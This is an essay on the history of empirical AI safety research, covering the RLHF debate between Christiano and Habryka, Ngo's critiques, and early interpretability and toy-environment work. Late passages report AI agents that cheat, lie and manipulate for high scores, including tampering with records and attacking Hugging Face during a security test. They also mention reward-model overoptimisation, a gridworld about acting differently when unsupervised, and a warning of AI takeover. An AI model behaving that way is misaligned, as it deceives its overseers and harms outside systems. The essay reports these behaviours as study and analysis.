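In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a general reason to put off research on distant risks. People are bad at predicting the far future, so work done decades ahead may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach to the right one. Others might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that point had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

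Some of the early experiments fit this description. In mid-2017 Christiano and his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford tried a prototype of RLHF on language models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network. The results did not look promising enough to pursue at larger scale, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, soon replaced LSTMs. Small models were poor subjects even when they were transformers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that RLHF lowered smaller models' scores on a wide range of tests. After RLHF, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did better than before when they had no worked examples to follow, and as well as before when they had a few.

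Christiano conceded part of this point in the comments under his 2023 post. He said the most compelling argument against the impact of his RLHF work is that most of the follow-up research did not do very well on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and seems to have started working only later, so "you could have just waited until people would do it anyway". He had expected two follow-ups to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3: debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and decomposition, which breaks a hard question into easier ones. He says he was off by a factor of about a hundred.

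He was talking about methods that build on RLHF. He still thinks RLHF itself was worth developing early, although he also thinks somebody would have developed it eventually.

Later work on debate supports his concession. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe the earlier results as mixed, with gains mostly where the judge could not see the evidence. In their experiments, a strong model answered programming problems and visual puzzles, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Compared with letting the first model argue for its answer unopposed, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in the three most capable of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped where it was better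 than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them.

Five pairings are few, and size alone does not explain the split, since one of the failures involved a model with 120 billion parameters and one of the successes a model with 122 billion. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of argument added nothing measurable to the critic's opening statement. A team that had spent 2018 perfecting the back-and-forth of debate might have been working on the part that mattered least, at least for judging answers. (The experiments did not test whether the extra rounds help when debate is used in training.)

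The waiting argument is strong against early findings but much weaker against early training and standing. Ord himself exempted work that improves people's skills or brings more people in, which he thought could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also allowed that some early research might be needed to give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. This is nearly the defenders' whole case. But Ord did not think research was necessarily the best way to get these benefits, and his main example of growth was persuading other people to join the cause.

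Christiano's concession is also an argument for choosing different early experiments rather than for doing only theory. His alternative to working on debate was to spend the interval on approaches that work better at small scale, which would still have taught people to run experiments.

Another difficulty with waiting is that nobody knew how long the wait would be. Ord drew on a survey of experts and assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later. Cotra reasoned similarly about practical know-how in 2021. She expected people to develop most of it eventually anyway, but thought having it sooner could be quite valuable, especially if little time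 remained.

### The experiments happened without MIRI

OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley had safety researchers by 2017, so if others in the field had turned to empirical research earlier, they would have joined work that was already under way. The tenth person on a problem usually adds less than the first, because the first finds the easy results.

Even the people who led this work may have sped it up only modestly. Christiano led OpenAI's 2020 project using RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that, without him, a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality would not have appeared for another year or so. If one of the field's most experienced leads sped the work up by about a year, an average extra experimenter presumably sped it up by much less.

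Habryka was less sure that others would have filled the gap. He pointed out in 2023 that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities to have set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and many of the same people worked there. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. But Habryka thought Schulman was also motivated by safety. It is hard to say what OpenAI would have done without its safety researchers, because some of their likely replacements were safety researchers too.

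The best reply to the assumption of diminishing returns is Cotra's claim that in a nearly empty field each newcomer makes the next one more useful. To compare the two assumptions, suppose ten people were running safety experiments in 2016 and five more had joined them. If the value of the work grows with the square root of the number of people, the extra five increase it by 22%. If it grows in proportion to the number of pairs who could work together or learn from each other, they increase it by 133%, because the number of pairs rises from 45 to 105.

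Neither formula is based on data, and Cotra called her view a personal intuition. Increasing returns would also have depended on where the newcomers worked. Five more people could have joined the researchers already in Berkeley or at DeepMind, but at an institute that kept its results private they would have had only each other to work with.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it did harm by making AI more capable. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that one has to weigh the benefits of developing RLHF sooner against the harms. Sceptics who discount the good that early experimenters did because others would have done the same work must discount the harm for the same reason.

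## The case that closer ties to machine learning did harm

Some critics accept that early safety experiments had an effect, but think part of it was harmful. They argue that the experiments, and the people who learned from them, sped up AI, and that alignment researchers damaged their own ideas by rewording them for a machine learning audience. Defenders can't answer either argument by counting the people trained or the respect won, because these critics think that skill and respect led to the harm.

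### What ChatGPT was worth

Habryka made the first charge in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano had just written that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income. Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, calling it roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

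When Christiano questioned the $10 billion, Habryka set out how he would defend it:

| Step | Habryka's figure |
|---|---|
| Total investment in AI in 2023 | $200–500 billion |
| Typical variation from year to year | about half of the total |
| Part of the variation that depends on products | about half |
| Variation that products could explain | $50–125 billion |
| Share of this that ChatGPT must explain to be worth $10 billion | 8–20% |
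| Share of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | at least half |

Habryka worked partly backwards from $10 billion. He calculated how much of the variation ChatGPT would have to explain to reach that figure, and found the result, 8 to 20%, believable for the biggest AI product in years. The total, the two halves and RLHF's share are all guesses. Another participant thought the total was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together. With that total, products could explain only $12.5 billion, and ChatGPT would have to account for 80% of it.

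Christiano first objected that if every important event of those years got this much credit, the effects would add up to many times the variation to be explained. He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. When effects are independent, their squares add up, so a hundred causes that each moved investment by $10 billion, up or down, would typically move the total by only $100 billion.

Christiano and Habryka ended closer together than they began. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised AI investment by 2 to 5%, and guessed that its release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go to AGI more directly than most AI spending does, and so gave it three to five times the weight. He also worried that more companies would join the race and make regulation harder, effects that an estimate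 in weeks doesn't measure.

If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's figure, it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks. Christiano puts the effect of his own work, which included early language model training as well as RLHF, at perhaps a few days. He also guesses, wildly by his own account, that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days, so his two guesses are at least consistent. He also thinks that losing a week did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018.

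### Would something simpler have done as well?

The most important guess in the dispute is how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good conversations. In his view, people were reacting to a chatbot that anyone could easily use and to progress since GPT-3 that they had not noticed. In the comparisons he had seen between an OpenAI model with supervised fine-tuning and a later one with RLHF, the differences were real but modest.

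Habryka objected to judging a model by how well it usually answers. The biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been the controversial things they said, and he expected RLHF to give finer control over that. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon produced unhinged replies, which seemed to support his view. Habryka relied on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But a third participant thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since two older models trained without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages there to steer it.

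Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the alignment field. He cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ngo adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had received supervised fine-tuning. That would make the result strong evidence against Christiano, but that detail is not in the sentence he quotes from OpenAI. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows that some kind of fine-tuning matters a great deal, but not which kind. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, also suspects that the small model had learned to suit the particular raters.

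Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has said of his company's early chatbot, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," but he too was comparing it with raw networks. None of this evidence compares ChatGPT with the supervised version Christiano has in mind, so how much RLHF contributed remains a matter of judgement.

Christiano's other reply is that companies would have built RLHF anyway once it mattered to their income, unless some cruder method worked as well. This is a convincing argument that RLHF would have arrived eventually, but a less convincing one that it would have arrived as early. Ngo extends Habryka's point about safety-motivated replacements to the whole industry. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all developed systems like ChatGPT in 2022, and safety researchers were deeply involved in all three. Each could say that the others would do the work anyway. Little would have changed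 if only one had stopped, but RLHF might have come a good deal later if all three had.

### Cotra's ratio

Cotra had addressed the worry in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. She estimated that AI spending was tens of billions of dollars a year, about a hundred times the spending on the kind of alignment experiments she was proposing. An extra dollar for those experiments would therefore have to draw in about $100 of AI investment to raise both totals by the same percentage.

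She thought this unlikely, because it is hard to get that much leverage even on purpose, and AI labs were already trying hard to excite investors. Some of the experiments would also replace similar work that others would have done for profit. She was also not convinced that speeding up AI was bad overall.

The $100 threshold comes from two rough totals. The test also assumes that 1% more safety work makes up for 1% more AI investment, which someone who thinks most safety work is useless will not accept. By Habryka's numbers, a famous success might pass the threshold. If RLHF drew in $5 billion, it passes as long as the research cost less than $50 million, nearly five times the whole safety field's forecast spending for 2017. However, Habryka's total for AI investment is roughly ten times Cotra's. Using his total raises the threshold to about $1,000, and RLHF then passes only if the research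 cost less than $5 million. Neither Habryka nor Cotra said what the research cost.

Cotra conceded that exciting demonstrations attract far more investment than written arguments do, and she became somewhat less enthusiastic about her proposal, largely because she deferred to people who were more worried. Her concession complicates the claim that standing with machine learning researchers was a benefit, because an experiment that impresses them will often impress investors too.

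### The people as well as the method

Christiano thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped to train language models, not anything to do with RLHF. *What just happened?* develops this argument. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei justified building much larger models at OpenAI partly by saying that safety research needed them. Ngo also recalls John Schulman presenting WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project, on the grounds that models able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and Ngo understands that ChatGPT reused much of its code.

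If this account is right, it weakens the human capital argument, because someone who knows how to make a large model work can move from safety to capabilities without learning anything new, or do both at once under the name of safety.

Defenders often replied with the "overhang" argument that if safety researchers held back from an obvious improvement, others would make it later and more suddenly, when AI was more dangerous. Ngo complains that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they were working on, which left almost nothing to slow progress down later. One commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which concerns how long the world spends at each level of capability. On this reading, reaching a level sooner, when less computing power is available, may make progress beyond it slower. But Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and disagrees with Ngo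 on much else, now thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked.

Marks accepted many of Ngo's examples of acceleration but objected that Ngo assumed the benefits of the same work were almost nil without examining them. He also thought some acceleration was unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes the products more valuable. He defended Christiano's decision to work on RLHF before debate, because unless researchers have studied the simpler method first, they can't tell whether a success with debate came from the arguing or just from the human ratings.

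Ngo replied that weighing the benefits would require comparing what happened with imagined histories that nobody can assess reliably. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. He thinks the alignment field fits this pattern because it set out to favour alignment over capabilities and did the reverse.

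A commenter on an earlier essay in the same series, also titled *What just happened?*, doubted that the outcome shows anyone chose badly. The commenter argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment while models were weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. On this view, perhaps no available strategy would have done much better.

### Ideas reworded for machine learning

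Ngo had made the second charge in February 2026, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. An ontology, as he uses the word, is the set of basic concepts a field uses to describe its subject. In the machine learning of the 2010s, an agent's goal was whatever reward function its designers had set, so even giving an AI an instruction in ordinary English did not fit the field's concepts. Alignment researchers had other concepts, such as situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Ngo thinks the evidence from language models shows that these concepts describe AI better, and that alignment researchers wasted time, and sometimes confused themselves, by translating them for people who were not ready to accept them. He says Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, pushed hard for engagement with machine learning's concepts, "which I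 count as a significant mistake".

One of Ngo's examples is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training and then competently pursues the wrong thing in a new setting. An agent that has always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level may learn to run right, and keep doing so after someone moves the coin. The term implies that there was a correct way to generalise from the training and that the agent missed it. Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that "correct" has no clear meaning here, since running right and fetching the coin fit the training equally well. In an earlier forum discussion, however, one participant named goal misgeneralisation among the recent concepts that had clarified their thinking.

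Another example is OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever took up after he began taking alignment seriously. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measure how far it outperforms the weaker model. The weak model stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Ngo thinks the project stuck so closely to machine learning's concepts that it was unpromising from the start, and wishes he had criticised it publicly as well as inside OpenAI. A commenter remembered the framing as a deliberate way to let machine learning researchers contribute to alignment, and agreed that it had not worked out.

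Ngo is equally critical of his own paper, "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective", which argues in machine learning terms that systems trained with human feedback could learn to deceive their trainers and pursue unintended goals. He says that making alignment concepts understandable to machine learning researchers was in some sense its main aim, and he now thinks it much less valuable than he once did. He is less critical of a MIRI paper that tried to formalise the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources. He thinks it was not very useful but doubts that it confused many people.

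Ngo is unsure about out-of-context reasoning, a term the researcher Owain Evans uses for a model's ability to use facts from its training that its instructions do not mention. Describing the idea in machine learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others run interesting experiments. Ngo also grants that, more generally, machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in existing work. He would still have waited until the ideas were stronger before exposing them to machine learning researchers.

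Other commenters on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* questioned Ngo's alternatives. One thought it unrealistic to delay experiments until honesty is understood scientifically. Another dismissed the research Ngo cites as original, which treats models as adopting characters or personas, calling it unfalsifiable "just so stories".

Ngo has first-hand knowledge of this history, but he gives his impression of which ideas confused people and does not measure the confusion. His three main examples also date from the 2020s, so they do not show that early experiments had this effect. They are evidence against rewording ideas to gain acceptance, which people can do without running experiments, as Ngo did in his own paper.

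His account even supports experimenting sooner. He says that explaining alignment concepts to machine learning researchers was laborious before compelling evidence existed. Earlier evidence might have reduced that work, but perhaps not by much, because the small networks of 2014 could hardly have shown anything like situational awareness.

### What theory built

Theorists also gained skills and respect. Christiano wrote several agent foundations papers before he worked on RLHF, so years of theory did not stop him from becoming one of the field's leading experimenters and may have helped. In the 2022 exchange with Cotra, Habryka pointed out that theoretical work had established that there was an alignment problem and persuaded people like her to work on it. Cotra agreed that this had mattered a great deal, and compared it to founding a company whose founder might end up with a tenth of the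 shares. But she valued attempts to solve the problem, such as logical induction, much less. The theory that brought people in was mostly argument about why AI might be dangerous, and people could have kept making that argument while others ran experiments.

The mathematical work seems to have earned respect mainly inside the field, though the evidence is anecdotal. In the discussion of Ngo's second retrospective, one commenter complained that nobody offers talks or podcasts to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who led the work on logical induction, and reported finding only a couple of his presentations on YouTube. Habryka replied that in his own circle Garrabrant is very well respected, and that having worked on capabilities at a lab is a serious mark against someone.

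In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, described the disadvantages of staying away from capabilities work. In early 2023 his group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but it wrote none of them up and continued its theoretical work on agents composed of other agents. He said that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Its funding has since improved.

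Distance from machine learning did not guarantee good judgement either. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, objected in a comment on the first *What just happened?* essay that Ngo was ignoring how bad MIRI's own strategy had been. Dai said that MIRI had for years planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include a single philosopher, and that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. He cited a plan from around 2013, which he had not seen MIRI clearly retract until much later, and a former employee's recollection that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating the plan. He also argued that the plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agency and MIRI never got past that step to anything dangerous.

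Ngo's defence fits what happened, since MIRI's private research failed and seems to have hurt nobody outside the institute. But it defends the plan as safe, which doesn't answer Dai's criticism of its quality. A plan that was harmless because it failed is weak evidence that the field thought more clearly when it worked in isolation.

### Four questions that divide the three positions

Much of the disagreement between defenders of early experiments, sceptics and those who allege harm comes down to four questions of fact:

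1. **Did skills and tools carry over from early networks to language models?** The case for starting early needs them to have done so. If they did not, the acceleration charge also loses force, since skills that were no use on language models can't have done much to speed them up.
2. **Were experienced people scarce when the field turned to experiments?** If research leads were easy to hire, an earlier start would have saved little time.
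3. **Did early entrants change the labs?** Defenders and those who allege harm both think so, and disagree about whether the change was for the better. Sceptics expect that the labs would have done much the same without them.
4. **What changed minds in machine learning?** If safety researchers' experiments did, standing was worth pursuing. If more capable models or the theorists' arguments did, the field could have spared itself much of the effort to win acceptance.

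## Did skills and tools from early networks carry over to language models?

Early safety experiments mostly used networks that played games, controlled simulated robots or recognised images. Within a few years most of the field had moved to language models.

Methods, code, know-how and people carried over from early networks to language models to different degrees. RLHF is the best-documented case, because overlapping groups of researchers wrote up each stage.

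### The 2017 method

In reinforcement learning an agent needs a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A programmer can take this number from the score of a video game, but it is hard to write a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. People can judge such things by looking. But an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can afford to watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by training a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. Their system ran in a loop:

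1. The agent practises in a game or simulation.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model learns to give higher totals to the clips people preferred.
4. The agent learns to earn as much of this predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips.

Step 3 depends on a formula. If *R*(A) is the predicted reward summed over every moment of clip A, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A to B is

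*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is a logistic function of the difference between the two clips' total rewards. The chance is 50% when the totals are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

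The method needed little human feedback. With 700 comparisons per task, agents did nearly as well on simulated robotics as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in a driving game it beat a standard agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

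The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, and other researchers had already been training agents on people's preferences for several years. The advance was to make the approach efficient enough for deep networks and much harder tasks.

### From games to text

Christiano and Radford made the first attempt to apply RLHF to language, a prototype they abandoned in 2017. The next steps took far longer than Christiano had planned. Geoffrey Irving, who was convinced that language was the most important place to study the method, joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018. According to Christiano, the team had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models because colleagues were still developing GPT-2, the model it would use. Code written for Atari games probably didn't help much with that work.

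For the team's first results, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labellers four pieces of text at a time and asked them to pick the best. Five thousand of these choices were enough to make GPT-2 continue stories in a happier or more vivid style. Labellers preferred the retrained model's text to the original's at least 86% of the time.

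The training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices by labellers, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text it was meant to summarise. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. When the researchers labelled summaries themselves, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the labellers less than half the time.

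The most important addition in 2019 was a penalty for drifting from the original model. The language model no longer tried to maximise the reward model's score *r* alone, but

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*))

*x* is the text the model receives and *y* is its response. *π* and *ρ* are the probabilities that the new model and the original model, respectively, give to that response, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a response ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3*β*. Training without the penalty produced nonsense that the reward model scored highly, such as "easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it when training networks to produce music and dialogue.

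They also wrote down some lessons that usually go unrecorded. One night a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model learned to produce fluent text that was as bad as possible under the labellers' instructions, which in practice meant sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line.

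One lesson from the small networks may have done some harm when it was applied to language models. In 2017, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept rallies going endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Ziegler and colleagues began their language work with the same belief and built a system in which labelling and training ran together. This made the software hard to debug and probably made the labelling worse, because bad labelling often went unnoticed until a run was over. For the style tasks, labels collected beforehand worked just as well. Labels collected during training did help with summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues decided that they should arrive in large batches.

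### Better labelling, then a product

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, acted on these lessons. They collected comparisons in batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). These percentages are for choices between two summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 figures for choices among four.

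A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the smaller model's advantage came from writing longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality examples for the imitating model, so the experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of labellers' time than examples.

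The work had also come to require much more labour and computing. The 2017 experiments took at most about five hours of human time per task, whereas the 2020 training data took thousands of hours, and the final round of training for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU is a chip used to train neural networks). The new skills were largely in recruiting, instructing and checking labellers, which had mattered much less when labellers were judging which of two clips showed a better backflip.

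OpenAI then applied the method to the requests that people were sending to its models, and called the resulting models InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers first trained GPT-3 directly on example answers that about 40 contractors had written. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train a reward model with the 2017 formula. They kept the penalty for drift. RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard tests, so they also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training.

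The comparison that Ngo cites was between the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, and plain GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's labellers also preferred InstructGPT to a supervised version of GPT-3 in 73% of comparisons, so in their judgement RLHF added something beyond training on good examples. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

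| Paper | Systems | Human feedback | Authors | Of whom on an earlier paper in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Game and robot agents | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | 6 | – |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries | 8 | 3 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Models in the style of GPT-3 (up to 6.7 billion) | About 65,000 comparisons | 9 | 6 |
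| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-3 (up to 175 billion) | Example answers for about 13,000 requests, rankings for 33,000 | 20 | 5 |

Only Christiano is an author of all four papers. Dario Amodei is on the first three, and Jeff Wu is on the last three. Tom Brown is on the 2017 and 2019 papers, Nisan Stiennon, Daniel Ziegler and Alec Radford are on the 2019 and 2020 papers, and Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe are on the 2020 and 2022 papers. Jan Leike, who helped write the 2017 paper at DeepMind, returned to this series of papers in 2022 as one of the two leaders of OpenAI's alignment team.

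The continuity was strongest between 2019 and 2020, when it mattered most. The team had just learned how badly labelling could go wrong, and most of the same people fixed the problems within a year. A newcomer could have read about those problems in the 2019 paper, but would not have known from experience which mistakes by labellers to look for.

Ziegler's case supports the sceptics, though. The engineer prepared for about six weeks before applying to OpenAI, and by September 2019 was the first-named author of the team's paper. Someone with a good background in machine learning could apparently learn the work fast in a team that already had experienced leads.

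Much of what made RLHF work on language also came from outside safety research. The transformer, the pretrained models and the reinforcement learning algorithm that replaced those used in 2017 were general advances in machine learning. In 2019 a separate group, Böhm and colleagues, published a method for learning a reward for summaries from human ratings, so the idea would probably have reached language models without OpenAI's safety team. But they used ratings of only 2,500 summaries, and their work does not show that anyone else was about to build the labelling operation behind InstructGPT.

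### RLHF in 2026

Research on agents that learn from preferences still uses comparisons between short clips. *PAWS* (2026) trains agents on pairs of short clips because people find it hard to judge long stretches of behaviour reliably. *SP3O* (2026) also compares clips, but drops the reward model, the network that Christiano and colleagues built to learn from such comparisons. It instead estimates directly from people's choices how much better one clip is than another.

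AI companies now also train language models on rewards that involve no human judgement, such as whether a program passes its tests. In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto about where training for high scores is leading. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the host, Rob Wiblin, summarises Christiano's argument that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) recounts an example from the first lecture, in which AI agents taking a computer-security test tampered with records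 and attacked the platform Hugging Face to get a good result.

The early experiments had produced small versions of this problem. The Pong agent earned its predicted reward without trying to win, and the 2019 summariser exploited a shortcut that labellers were taking. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training a model progressively harder against a fixed reward model. Its summaries improved at first and then got worse, until people tended to dislike the ones the reward model scored highest.

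This finding has lasted better than most of the code, which suggests that early results could be useful. It has not yet led to a reliable solution, and in the lectures Christiano called the existing fixes promising but partial. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects that people will soon have to rely on AI to check other AI systems, because much of AI development will be too hard for humans to follow. Six years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had named tasks that humans can't easily judge as the next thing to work on.

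### Interpretability: from pictures to text

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2016 agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", started with networks that recognise images. At Google, Olah and colleagues developed a way to picture what a single unit in such a network responds to. They took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels little by little until the unit responded as strongly as possible. In 2018 they released their software, Lucid, for anyone to use.

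Later, at OpenAI, Olah's group studied how units work together. They found, for example, that a unit detecting cars drew on units for windows, car bodies and wheels, and looked for the windows above the wheels. They called such a group of connected units a circuit. They also found units that responded to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which made the network harder to read. (Most of the work on circuits appeared in 2020, slightly after the period this account treats as early.)

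Making pictures of what a unit responds to did not carry over well to language models. The method changes an image's pixels slightly, again and again, until the unit responds. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so there is no equally simple way to do this with a sentence. Lucid, a tool for making these pictures, also ran on an old version of Google's machine learning software. An outside programmer rewrote it for PyTorch, which most researchers had come to prefer, but it remained a tool for images.

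The questions and concepts carried over much better. After Olah moved to Anthropic, the group there began publishing on language models in December 2021, and its papers are collected in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. One paper from March 2022 argues that a particular kind of circuit is the main mechanism by which language models learn from examples in their prompt. Another uses tiny networks to explain why a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts, a problem the group had met in image networks.

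Some researchers also moved from early networks to language models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* lists the 27 people who wrote a 2025 Anthropic paper on tracing circuits in language models, including Olah and Shan Carter, who had worked together on image networks. Most of the others joined later, so the research group grew mainly by recruiting people who had never needed to learn the old tools.

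New tools have also replaced each other quickly. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable. These networks break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The same year, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) had a better version, which also included an improvement someone else had made in the meantime. But the new version fits into the same place as the original, so a researcher who had learned to use the original could switch without much trouble.

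During 2026 the team also changed its main goal, which had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what they write. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models misbehave, as they did when they broke into real systems during security tests. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

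Full understanding was the goal that justified years of work on circuits, and two of the leading teams no longer put it first. This change hurts the original plan more than it hurts the researchers, because the new work still consists of finding out what a model is representing when it acts, which they had been practising. The early work is therefore easier to defend as training for people who can look inside a network than as a route to complete explanations, although new recruits have done much of the recent work.

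### Toy environments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from a group at DeepMind, presents a set of simple grid worlds that each illustrate one safety problem. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. In another world, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut but is sometimes absent, and a safe agent should avoid the shortcut either way. In cases like the second, the researchers judge the agent by a different score from the one it sees. The designers hoped the worlds would serve as minimal checks, because an agent that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one.

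OpenAI released Safety Gym two years later. In it, simulated robots move towards a goal while avoiding hazards, and every mistake adds to a running cost. Each robot should collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost below a fixed limit. Progress on the task is therefore measured separately from safety, whereas an ordinary reward would combine the two in one number.

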